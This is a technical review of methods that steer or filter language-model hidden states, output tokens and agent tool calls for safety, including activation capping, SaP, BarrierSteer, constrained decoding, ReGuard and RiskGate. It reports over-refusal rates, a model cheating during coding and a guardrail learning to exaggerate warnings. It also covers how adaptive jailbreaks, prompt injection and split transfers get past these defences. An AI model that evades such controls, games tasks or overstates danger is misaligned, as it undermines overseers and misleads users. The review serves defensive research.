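The axes differed considerably between languages. At layer 32, their cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A similarity of 0.378 means that moving a hidden state by one unit along the English axis raises its component along the Swahili axis by only 0.378, and the rest of the movement changes something else. The axes agree somewhat better at later layers, where the cap acts, but those for languages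 with less text on the web remain further from the English axis.

The floor is a more immediate problem because, averaged over layers 46 to 53, the model's default state was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. An English cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages, even when no user was trying to draw it out of character. The changes would generally be largest in the languages with the least text on the web.

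The researchers measured hidden states but did not generate text with the cap on, so it is unclear whether these changes would do harm. The default assistant may be weaker in these languages, in which case strengthening it could help. Harmful replies in low-resource languages were closer to the default state than those in high-resource languages, which supports this explanation, though the comparison covered only eight languages. But the English axis may also be a poor measure of how assistant-like a Swahili reply is, in which case the cap would disturb good replies for no benefit.

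Steering experiments in nine languages suggest that the English direction is still useful. Steering strongly towards the assistant end cut clearly harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the English direction worked about as well as each language's own. Recalibrating the floor therefore seems more urgent than recalibrating the direction. A separate floor for each language would be easy to calculate, but the software would then have to choose one when a user mixes languages or asks for a translation.

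### Staying in character and staying safe

*The Assistant Axis* found in its tests that hidden states near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful responses, which is the best argument for treating character as a safety measure. But distance from the assistant end is only a rough guide to danger. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from it, so a floor on this axis cannot distinguish between them, even though the model complied with harmful requests more often when playing the demon.

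Capping can hinder harmless uses. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved models away from the assistant end, and a novelist may want that. None of the four capability tests measures fiction or role-play, so a cap could make a model write worse without lowering its scores.

The default character may also be a poor standard. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses an argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, whose details the model fills in from patterns in its training data. If some of those details are bad, capping preserves them. *The Assistant Axis* accepts a version of this point and treats building a good character as a separate task from holding a model to it.

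A model can also misbehave while sounding like a normal assistant. Coding was among the subjects that kept models closest to the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, yet the cheating that Meek and colleagues studied happened during coding. A floor on that axis might never have activated. Meek and colleagues needed a ceiling on a different direction, so a designer who wanted to limit both cheating and drift away from the assistant character would have to enforce at least two constraints at once.

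## Can hidden states be moved into a learned safe region?

Activation capping limits one component of a hidden state, along a direction that researchers derived from role-play. A designer who wants to prevent harmful replies in general can instead train a classifier on the hidden states behind safe and unsafe replies. The classifier's boundary encloses a learned safe region, and software can push any state that falls outside back towards it. Chen, As and Krause (2025) build the region from linear limits in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, and call their method SaP, for Safety Polytope. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use curved boundaries and a faster correction in *Barrier Steering*, and call their method BarrierSteer.

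### Learning the facets

SaP first passes the hidden state *h* through a "concept encoder", which computes a longer list of features:

f(h) = max(0, Wh + b).

The maximum applies to each entry separately, and training sets W and b. In the main experiments the encoder turns 1,536 or 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. A state counts as safe if

φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k.

Each of these inequalities is a facet of the polytope. Training adds a penalty for every facet that a safe example violates or nearly violates. An unsafe example has to clearly violate only one facet. An assignment rule spreads the unsafe examples over different facets so that a few facets aren't responsible for excluding all of them. Another penalty keeps most features at zero.

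The facets specialise even though the training labels are only "safe" or "unsafe". After training on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm, one facet reacted most strongly to bullying and another to sexual content.

The facets are flat in the space of features, but the encoder can bend them in the space of hidden states. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, with features max(0, h) and max(0, −h), and a facet requires the features to add up to at least 1. A state is safe if h ≥ 1 or h ≤ −1, which leaves a gap between the two safe regions. The guarantees for convex sets therefore don't apply, and the nearest safe state may not be unique.

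Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 30 facets for their best results. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that far fewer can work when each kind of harm has its own classifier. They replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a hidden state with a few active features and can rebuild the state from them. With this change, two facets worked best for 12 of the 14 kinds of harm on Qwen3.5-9B.

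### SaP's correction

When a state violates a facet, SaP looks for the smallest change that satisfies them all:

minimise ‖h − h₀‖₁ subject to φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k,

where h₀ is the state the model computed. The subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the correction in a few coordinates. For example, the point (2, 2) exceeds the limit 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 by 2. Under this distance, the nearest admissible point is (1, 2), which changes only the first coordinate. Ordinary distance would give (1.2, 1.6).

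The software solves this problem only approximately. It replaces the limits with penalties and takes 100 gradient steps, each a small change to *h* that lowers the total loss. The loss also includes a term that rewards moving further inside the limits. For Qwen2-1.5B this term had a weight of 5,000, compared with 10 for violations, so a corrected state may end up deep inside the region and far from the nearest safe point.

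Chen and colleagues edited layer 20 of three models and tested them with nine attacks, most from the HarmBench benchmark. They trained each polytope on the three attacks that worked best against that model, excluding Adaptive Attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that elicit the requested harmful output. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | ASR before | ASR with SaP | MMLU before | MMLU with SaP |
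|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The average for Qwen2 combines two very different results. Adaptive Attack succeeded every time, with or without SaP, while SaP reduced the average success rate of the other eight attacks to about 0.8%.

The figure for Ministral needs a different caution, because SaP made this model write incoherent text under many attacks. Such text isn't harmful, so the ASR counts it as a successful defence, just as it counts a sensible refusal. The exam scores don't show the problem either, because they come from ordinary questions.

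Two comparisons show how much the results depend on the correction itself. In the first, the software used the same polytope but replaced the current token with "Sorry" whenever a state fell outside it. Ministral's ASR fell to about 0.2%, but its exam score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, not far above guessing. The polytope evidently excludes many harmless states, and SaP's corrections must have changed those too little to make the answers wrong.

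In the second comparison, an ordinary neural network classified Ministral's states slightly more accurately than the polytope (92.9% against 90.8%). But when Chen and colleagues steered with this classifier, the GCG attack, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 1.9% under SaP. Accurate classification is therefore not enough for steering, because a correction can produce a state that the classifier labels safe while the model still writes harmful text.

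Tran and colleagues later tested SaP on harmful requests that were absent from its training data. It only reduced Ministral's ASR from 51.2% to 23.9%, and it gave Llama2 no protection. They were promoting a competing method, but their test is stricter and closer to what a deployed system would face.

### Curved barriers and a single step

BarrierSteer learns several barrier functions bₖ(h), each a small neural network. Training requires every barrier to be non-negative at each safe example and at least one to be clearly negative at each unsafe one. The main experiments use four barriers.

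To avoid solving a quadratic program with several constraints, the method merges the barriers into a smooth version of their minimum:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κbₖ(h)).

B never exceeds the smallest barrier, so keeping B non-negative keeps all the barriers non-negative. As with the merged obstacle limits earlier, B is at most ln(K)/κ below the smallest of K barriers. If two barriers have the values 0.5 and 0.1, B is about 0.098 with κ = 10 but about −0.41 with κ = 1, although both barriers are positive.

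The correction applies the CBF condition used in robot safety filters. Tran and colleagues treat the hidden states of successive tokens as positions of a moving object, so the nominal velocity at token t is u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. When any barrier is negative, the method finds the velocity u nearest to u₀ that satisfies

∇B(hₜ) · u + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0,

and replaces the hidden state with hₜ₋₁ + u. This is a projection onto one half-space, so a formula gives the answer:

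new state = hₜ + max(0, −∇B · u₀ − αB) ∇B/‖∇B‖².

The method projects the change in the hidden state from one token to the next, so the result depends on both the previous state and the current one. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and B(h) = h, so states at or above 0 are safe.

| Previous state | Current state | α | Corrected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
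| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.01 | −1 |

Projecting the current state onto the safe region would give 0 in every row. BarrierSteer overshoots in the first row because it cancels the whole move towards danger. It barely helps in the second row. It does nothing in the last row because the state, though still unsafe, is already moving towards safety faster than the condition requires.

### How well BarrierSteer works

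Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and tested them on 80 others, again editing layer 20. In the table below, the first three columns of results are averages over nine standard attacks. The last three are results for Adaptive Attack, which searches for prompts that work while the defence is running.

| Model | Standard, no defence | Standard, SaP | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
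|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all standard attacks, but this protection did not always extend to adaptive ones. On Gemma, no standard attack succeeded, but 53% of adaptive attacks did. That figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. The stated setting for this comparison is α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 match those listed elsewhere for α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, 73% of adaptive attacks on Gemma succeeded, slightly more than with no defence.

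The size and direction of the correction seem to matter. Tran and colleagues also used the trained barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed edit to Gemma. Adding a fixed vector left the standard attack success rate at 18.2%, and removing the component along that vector left it at 12.5%.

BarrierSteer's speed is a clearer advantage. It took 2.40 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 190.67 for SaP. SaP still took 139.97 milliseconds when limited to a single gradient step, so most of its delay in this test came from fixed overhead rather than repeated steps. The difference is also smaller over a whole run, which includes the model's own computation and tokens that need no correction. Generating one set of replies took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

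A larger α makes the correction stronger but has a downside, as the next table shows for Qwen2-1.5B. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that the model refuses.

| α | Adaptive ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 (default) | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
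| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At α = 1 the model resists nearly all adaptive attacks, but it refuses three quarters of the harmless prompts and loses about a third of its exam score. The default setting roughly halves the mathematics score, though it looks like a reasonable compromise on the other measures. Weakening the correction tenfold doesn't restore the mathematics score. SaP and two fixed edits also scored between 12% and 13% in mathematics, so the cause may be something these methods share, perhaps the software that applies the edits. Whatever the cause, the claim that BarrierSteer preserves the model's abilities doesn't hold for this model.

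### Merging many barriers

Separate barriers let a designer cover a new kind of harm without retraining the existing barriers. To test this approach, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each risk category in the WildGuardMix dataset. The undefended model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of test prompts. A single barrier cut this rate to 4.7% on average, across all categories, and the merged barriers cut it to 0.86%.

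Merging may not fully explain the results. The best results came with very small values of κ, where B is a poor approximation to the minimum. With κ = 0.01 and 14 barriers, B can be as much as ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, below the smallest barrier. A very negative B requires a very large correction. With κ = 50, where B is close to the true minimum, the harmful rate was 7.6%, compared with 1.8% from solving the quadratic program with all 14 constraints.

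Tran and colleagues say a small κ helps because it takes more of the barriers into account. A simpler explanation may be that it pushes the hidden states harder. The published results for this experiment include only harmful rates, so we can't tell whether replies to harmless prompts got worse, as they did in the main experiment when α was large.

### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected velocity satisfies the CBF condition. Under their model of how hidden states move, a state inside the learned region therefore stays inside, and a violation outside it shrinks exponentially. They say this does not guarantee safe text in the worst case, and that one step may not bring a state into the region. Whether the theorem leads to safe text depends on how accurately they model the movement, how well the learned region matches the safe states, and how reliably those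 states produce safe text.

The model of movement assumes that the software can move the hidden state freely, as if setting a robot's velocity to any value. That is true for a single edit, but the theorem is about a path through successive tokens, and a language model doesn't carry its layer-20 state from one token to the next. It computes each new state from the layers below, using the text so far. An edit to layer 20 at one token can influence layer 20 at the next only by changing which word the model writes. A robot one metre from a wall will still be near it a moment later, but there is no comparable constraint between one hidden state and the next.

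The quality of the region is limited by the quality of its labels. Both methods label each reply as a whole and give that label to every token in it. In a harmful reply, the hidden states behind "Of course" and "the" therefore count as unsafe. Labelling every token turns a few hundred behaviours into about 2.75 million training examples per model, but many of the labels carry little information about their tokens. In Tran and colleagues' HarmBench experiments, the same automatic classifier labelled the training replies and scored the test replies. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the barriers won't learn to prevent that harm and the ASR won't include it.

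A harmful state that the classifier places inside the safe region gets no correction, however large α is. Uehara and colleagues report that, on 29,414 test examples resembling the training data, a single set of flat facets for all 14 kinds of harm missed 5.2% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe ones. The classifier has many chances to detect a problem in a long reply, so it may catch a larger share of whole replies. But an attacker can keep searching for prompts that it misses.

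Performance can also drop sharply on other data. In a separate test of 482 prompts on Qwen2-1.5B, the undefended model already blocked 82.4% of harmful requests. Adding a polytope check raised this to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

Better-shaped regions may reduce the errors. Uehara and colleagues enclosed the unsafe states in cones instead of separating them with planes, and accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.6%. They tested only classification, though. Cones would make correction harder because the safe region outside them isn't convex, and a state on a cone's central axis has many equally near safe states.

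A hidden state inside the safe region doesn't guarantee safe text, because later layers can still change what the model writes, as they can after capping.

### Which change counts as small?

SaP measures a correction by absolute changes and BarrierSteer by Euclidean distance. Both weight every coordinate of the hidden state equally. Several recent methods for steering models towards a chosen behaviour use other measures, which designers could also use for safety corrections.

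Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, weight the change by activation statistics. The cost of moving from h to x is

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. Moving along directions in which activations are usually large then costs more, on the assumption that the model uses those directions for many purposes.

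In the earlier example, capping moved (1, 0) to (1.24, 0.32) to raise its component along (0.6, 0.8) to 1. If the distance measure weights squared changes to the first coordinate four times as heavily, the smallest correction by that measure gives about (1.08, 0.44). This move is slightly longer in ordinary distance but changes the first coordinate only about a third as much.

Nguyen and colleagues also keep the length of the hidden state fixed and search among states of that length at a chosen angle to the target direction. On Qwen2.5-14B, the quantity this search minimises predicted lost accuracy well, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. But minimising it made little difference compared with simply rotating the state towards the target. Average accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points on four models, and the rate of successful steering changed by between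 −0.7 and +2.1 points.

*DIAL* (2026), a method for controlling how closely a model follows an instruction such as "Keep it short", makes the length adjustable. It projects the hidden state onto a half-space and then rescales the result by

λ + (1 − λ)‖h‖/‖p‖,

where p is the projected state. With λ = 1 this is ordinary projection, and with λ = 0 the original length returns. A small network chooses λ, the direction and the threshold at each token.

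For a safety limit, the order of capping and rescaling matters. Capping (1, 0) gave (1.24, 0.32), which has length 1.28. Shrinking it back to length 1 gives about (0.97, 0.25), whose component along (0.6, 0.8) is only 0.78, below the floor again. *DIAL* can learn thresholds that allow for this, but a designer who wants a hard limit has to impose it together with the length, as Nguyen and colleagues do with their angle.

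A third choice is to measure the change by its effect on the model's next word. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, approximate the KL divergence between the word probabilities before and after a small edit δ as

½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

J describes how the edit changes the final layer's state, and H how a change in that state affects the probabilities. If q is the direction in which the target behaviour increases fastest, the least disruptive edit that raises it by ρ is

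δ = ρ G⁻¹q/(qᵀG⁻¹q).

This has the same form as the weighted half-space formula, with G as the weighting. (G is often not invertible, so the method adds a small correction to it.)

Ordinary distance is a bad guide to these effects. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, nearly all the influence on the next word came from fewer than 0.2% of the dimensions, or about eight out of 4,096. Wang and colleagues tested the method by making models inflect verbs, for example to write "runs" instead of "run". At those layers, the version using ordinary distance disturbed the probabilities of unrelated words by a median of 1.8 times as much on Llama and 2.5 times as much on Qwen. At the deepest layers tested, the difference was no longer significant. Each edit also needs a few hundred partial runs of the model, which is far too slow for a filter that acts on every token.

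Minimising the effect on the output can also make a safety correction useless. Suppose a barrier depends equally on two coordinates of the hidden state, but only the first affects what the model writes. The least disruptive correction changes only the second, which satisfies the barrier but leaves the harmful sentence unaltered. *FishBack* avoids this in its experiments because it defines the target behaviour at the output. A barrier learned at layer 20 has no such link to the output, so a designer who minimised the effect on the output would need to check that corrections still change the text when they should.

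### Feedback across layers

SaP and BarrierSteer edit the state at layer 20 and don't measure it again until the next token. If later layers cancel part of the correction, neither method restores it. Feedback control would measure and correct the state after each of several layers, as capping does in a simple way.

Capping treats each layer separately, whereas linear optimal control computes the corrections together. It approximates each layer's effect on small changes with a matrix, then finds the corrections that reach a target at the end with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose a component has to rise by 1, and the one remaining layer halves any correction made before it. A single correction would have to be 2 before that layer or 1 after it, giving a square of 4 or 1. The smallest possible sum of squares is 0.8, from adding 0.4 before the layer and 0.8 after it.

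The feedback matters when the approximation is wrong. If the layer keeps only a quarter of the first correction, 0.1 remains instead of the expected 0.2. A fixed plan would still add 0.8 and end at 0.9, while a controller that measures the component after the layer would add 0.9 and reach 1.

This kind of control steers towards a target, so unlike projection, it changes states that were already acceptable. A designer could replace the target with an admissible region, which would turn the controller into a predictive safety filter that plans over layers instead of time. The filter would need the matrices for every layer, which depend on the text and are accurate only for small edits. It would also be wrong wherever the learned region is wrong, and would enforce a wrong boundary more firmly than a single edit does.

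## How are a model's words and an agent's tool calls projected?

A correction to a hidden state affects the text only through later layers, but software can also restrict the text directly. The usual method, constrained decoding, blocks forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This step is the KL projection described earlier, applied to one token at a time.

Developers use constrained decoding when the output, such as a database query or a call to a software tool, must follow an exact format. A grammar defines the valid texts, and a program called a parser works out which tokens may come next. In *GrammarRL* (2026), a token is admissible if the text up to and including it can still be completed into a valid text.

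### Each step is a projection, but the whole text is not

Suppose a model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, and the only valid texts are "ax" and "by". After "a", the model writes "x" with probability 0.01. After "b", it always writes "y". Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so masking doesn't change their probabilities. Masking then allows only one second token in each case, so the system writes "ax" 90% of the time.

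Without constraints, the model would write "ax" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "by" with probability 0.1. Conditioning on the text being valid therefore gives "ax" a probability of 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is 2.22 for the conditioned distribution and 4.14 for the masked one. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calls the masked distribution "locally projected" to distinguish it from the true conditional distribution.

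A formula in *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that the distortion arises because masking divides each token's probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens at that step. The original odds of "ax" against "by" are 0.09 to 1. At the second step of "ax", only 1% of the probability is on permitted tokens, so masking multiplies the odds by 100, to 9 to 1. Texts gain most when the model was least likely to finish them in a valid way.

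Masking can change a decision. Suppose a loan form accepts only "Approved" or "Rejected", and the model is about to write "Approved only if the tax return arrives". Masking permits the first word and blocks the rest, so the form records an unconditional approval. The output is valid, but a form with a third option for incomplete applications would have been much safer.

The distortion can occur even when a model gives every string the same probability. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), such a model writes strings of five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

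Masking can also reach a dead end where every next token is forbidden. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this may happen when software checks only for immediate errors, and that the software then has to backtrack. The text is like the car that has not hit the wall but can no longer stop. A grammar parser avoids this by allowing only beginnings that can still be completed, which are the textual equivalent of a controlled-invariant set. The model may still reach its length limit before it writes the ending.

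### Reducing the distortion

Let h be the probability that the model, continuing freely from a given beginning, would produce a valid text. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that the exact conditional probability of the next token is

p(token) × h(text with the token added)/h(text so far).

In the example, h is 0.01 after "a", 1 after "b" and 0.109 at the start. The formula gives "a" a probability of 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, which is the correct 8%. Masking only checks whether h is zero and treats all nonzero values as equal.

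Calculating h means adding up the probabilities of all valid endings. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the exact calculation is #P-hard even if the only rule is that the text must end at a fixed length. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast general method for them.

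The simplest exact alternative is rejection sampling, which generates complete texts and discards the invalid ones. It would take about nine attempts on average in the example, but about 1,000 if only 0.1% of texts were valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes ASAp, a method that learns from earlier attempts. ASAp aims to sample valid texts with their true conditional probabilities, which is called grammar-aligned decoding. It starts like ordinary masking, but after one visit to "a" in the example, it finds that only 1% of the continuations are valid and uses 0.01 as its estimate of h there. Long texts have many more beginnings to explore. The paper's own method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a replacement for a valid text and accepts or rejects it by a rule that gradually corrects the frequencies.

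Other methods make h easier to calculate. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses hidden Markov models, which are simpler statistical models of text, for constraints that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time. For language models that fill in many positions at once, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that its method samples exactly from the model's one-step predicted distribution, conditioned on the constraint. That one-step prediction treats the missing words as independent of one another.

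We can also make valid texts more likely before applying the mask, which lowers the KL divergence that masking causes. If a model is likely to start with an explanation instead of the required bracket, the permitted tokens may have only 1% of the probability, and the divergence is 4.6. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) lets the model write an unrestricted draft first and applies the constraint only to a second version. If the draft raises the permitted tokens' share to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.1. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs, much as engineers train a robot's policy with its filter on.

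### Barrier functions for text

Politeness can't be defined by a grammar the way a date format can. CBF-LLM, which Miyaoka and Inoue proposed in 2024, applies a control barrier function to the text. A classifier scores the text generated so far, and a filter limits how much the next token may lower that score.

Suppose scores below zero are unacceptable, the current score is 0.5 and each token may use up at most a fifth of the margin. The next score must then be at least 0.4. A token that would lower the score to 0.1 is blocked, although the resulting text would still be acceptable. The filter steers away from unacceptable text early, while many continuations remain. But the classifier has to judge unfinished sentences, so it may give "I could kill" a low score even if the next words would have been "for a coffee".

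Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, object that such filters let text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, which leaves little room for classifier errors. Their filter requires a fixed margin. They model the transformer's computation as continuous motion that the filter can push, and the permitted pushes form a half-space. They prove that if generation starts far enough from the threshold, it never loses the required margin. The proof assumes conditions on the model and the classifier that ensure a suitable push exists, and their simulations used only a small transformer. Because the margin is measured from the classifier's boundary, it doesn't protect against toxic text that the classifier scores as clearly safe.

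### Guardrails that predict consequences

ReGuard, a guardrail by Pandya and colleagues, learns from outcomes whether an action such as "steer left" will cause a crash, which neither a grammar nor a toxicity score can determine. It encodes the recent text descriptions of the world and the agent's actions as a latent state, an internal numerical summary. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, without a separate model that predicts the next latent state.

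Let ℓ be the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The safety value of a latent state is

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, this value is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts optimally. A single crash makes the whole path's value negative, whereas with an ordinary reward, which adds up over time, many safe steps could outweigh the crash.

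Reinforcement learning estimates this value for each action using the target

(1 − γ)ℓ(next) + γ min(ℓ(next), best value after next),

with γ = 0.99. If an action leaves the car 3 metres from an obstacle but the best value it can achieve afterwards is −0.5, the target is 0.03 − 0.495 = −0.465. The guardrail should then reject the action, even though nothing goes wrong in the next step. It passes actions with positive values and replaces the others with the action of its own safety policy.

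ReGuard is a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Pandya and colleagues trained it for the driving task for 66 hours on one graphics card. A simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model read a description of the scene and chose left, right or straight. The driving version learned to reach the goal as well as avoid failure. The table shows the results when each system steered the whole way.

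| System steering the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy with direct access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the policy with direct access to the simulator's state. The general-purpose models had no training on this task and are now old, so newer ones might do much better. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover, and classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own safety policy failed.

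The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter on three other Llama models and compared it with a flag-and-block guardrail. The guardrail was a classifier in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used content filter, that they trained to predict whether the next step would be a failure. It stopped the simulation when it detected danger. This gave it the lowest failure rate, but a real car cannot escape danger this way. The guardrail's success rate was no better than that of the unguarded models, while ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three.

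Adding a recovery policy to the classifier barely helped, even when the policy could reach the goal 81.9% of the time by steering throughout. The classifier looks one step ahead, so it switches to the recovery policy too late.

In the shopping test, an agent had at most five actions to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without the special training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, so that training may be unnecessary where a general model can already do the task. Eight carts are too few to rank the better systems.

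In a third test, ReGuard was given the correct steering choice and had to persuade another language model, which played a human driver, to follow it through written advice. When ReGuard intervened only in danger, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. A second simulated driver did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, and its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write in capitals. Such warnings may save a driver who is about to crash, but a system trained only on outcomes could also learn to exaggerate.

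To keep this advice readable, the method combines the original model's token scores with the learned safety values. At the settings used here, it multiplies each token's probability by e^(βQ), where Q is the token's safety value and β is 38, and then rescales. Of all distributions whose average safety value is at least as high as the result's, the result is the closest to the original in KL divergence. This step resembles a projection, but it makes unsafe tokens less likely without ruling them out.

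Pandya and colleagues give no formal safety guarantee, and their method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably. Such a simulator is much harder to build for office work or medical advice than for a car with two obstacles.

### Numeric limits on tool calls

Many agents act by sending numbers to other software. When those numbers control a machine, engineers can put an ordinary safety filter between the model and the motors, as the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes. Numbers that set payments, doses or server allocations can also have limits.

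Numerail is a proposed filter of this kind, with only an early prototype. It sensibly divides the work between two separate components. One projects the agent's numbers onto the permitted ranges, and the other then checks the result against every limit. If the check fails, the action is not carried out.

Suppose a customer-service agent proposes an $80 refund and a $60 credit, but each is capped at $75 and their total at $100. The nearest permitted pair is a $60 refund and a $40 credit. A program that checks this pair against the limits needs only three comparisons and one addition, so it can be far simpler than the program that found the pair. It would also catch rounding errors. For example, if three equal payments share a limit of $200, rounding each to the nearest cent gives $66.67 and a total of $200.01.

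The checker doesn't test whether the correction is the smallest possible, so a bug could still give customers less than they should get. The agent must also learn what actually happened, or it may tell the customer that $80 is on the way.

Limits on single tool calls are easy to evade. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each transfer looks normal, but together they match a pattern people use to stay below reporting thresholds. The filter has to keep a running total and shrink the permitted range after each payment.

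### When the nearest action is still wrong

Suppose an agent tries to send $5,000 to the wrong account and the limit is $1,000. Projection reduces the payment to $1,000, but the money still goes to the wrong account. The loss is smaller, but the payment is now valid and may attract less attention than a rejected one. Reducing the payment could cause trouble even if the account were right. If the $5,000 was for rent, for example, paying $1,000 may not prevent an eviction.

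Projection works best when the proposed action is roughly right and only its size is wrong. An attacker can violate this condition by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Projection then selects the permitted action closest to the one the attacker wanted.

Many actions have no useful measure of distance between them. Two account numbers that differ by one digit may belong to strangers, and deleting a backup is not close to deleting a temporary file, even if their names are nearly identical. A designer could invent a distance between recipients or files, but there would be little reason to trust a substitute chosen that way. For such choices, it's better to check the action against a list of allowed actions and, if it isn't there, block it or ask a person.

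An action that passes a check before execution can become unsafe if conditions change while it is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervisory layer for robot agents in 1,000 randomised simulations. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, about as many as other methods that check actions in advance. When conditions drifted during execution, it reduced how often the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2% of cases. The other methods did not monitor execution and detected none of these violations.

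### Agents that are always allowed to stop

Marín and Chaudhary base their system, RiskGate, on viability theory, the branch of mathematics that gave the viability kernel its name. RiskGate tracks changes in an agent's behaviour, differences in how the agent treats groups of people, and the stability of RiskGate's own settings. The agent is viable while all three stay within their limits. An automatic supervisor may leave the thresholds unchanged, tighten them or stop the agent. Stopping is always permitted, so the supervisor always has an admissible choice.

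They prove that the system can remain forever within the viable and stopped states. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the supervisor can stop the agent at the boundary and every stopped state counts as acceptable. They call the theorem "deliberately weak". A running agent would stay viable only if tightening counteracted drift quickly enough, which they assume but have not tested.

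Whether a stopped agent is safe depends on what it was doing. An agent that drafts emails can usually stop at any time. If an agent stops after withdrawing money from one account but before paying it into another, somebody has to finish the transfer. If an agent is steering a car, doing nothing can cause a crash, as Pandya and colleagues describe. For the theorem to apply to safety, designers would have to count only stopped states in which the outside world is also safe.

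The proof also assumes that the supervisor can act at the boundary. But an agent works in separate steps, so one large transfer may take it from well inside the limits to far outside them.

RiskGate tries to warn of trouble early by fitting a straight line to the last 50 values of a combined health score. In a worked example, the system gradually starts blocking one group of customers more often than others. Without intervention, the fairness measure would enter its warning zone after 157 operations and break its limit after 181. The combined score predicts trouble only after 1,219 operations, because the two healthy measures mask the failing one. Marín and Chaudhary call this estimate conservative, but a late warning is more dangerous than an early one. In the example, a separate limit on the difference between groups triggers an intervention in time. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured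 how well RiskGate works in practice.

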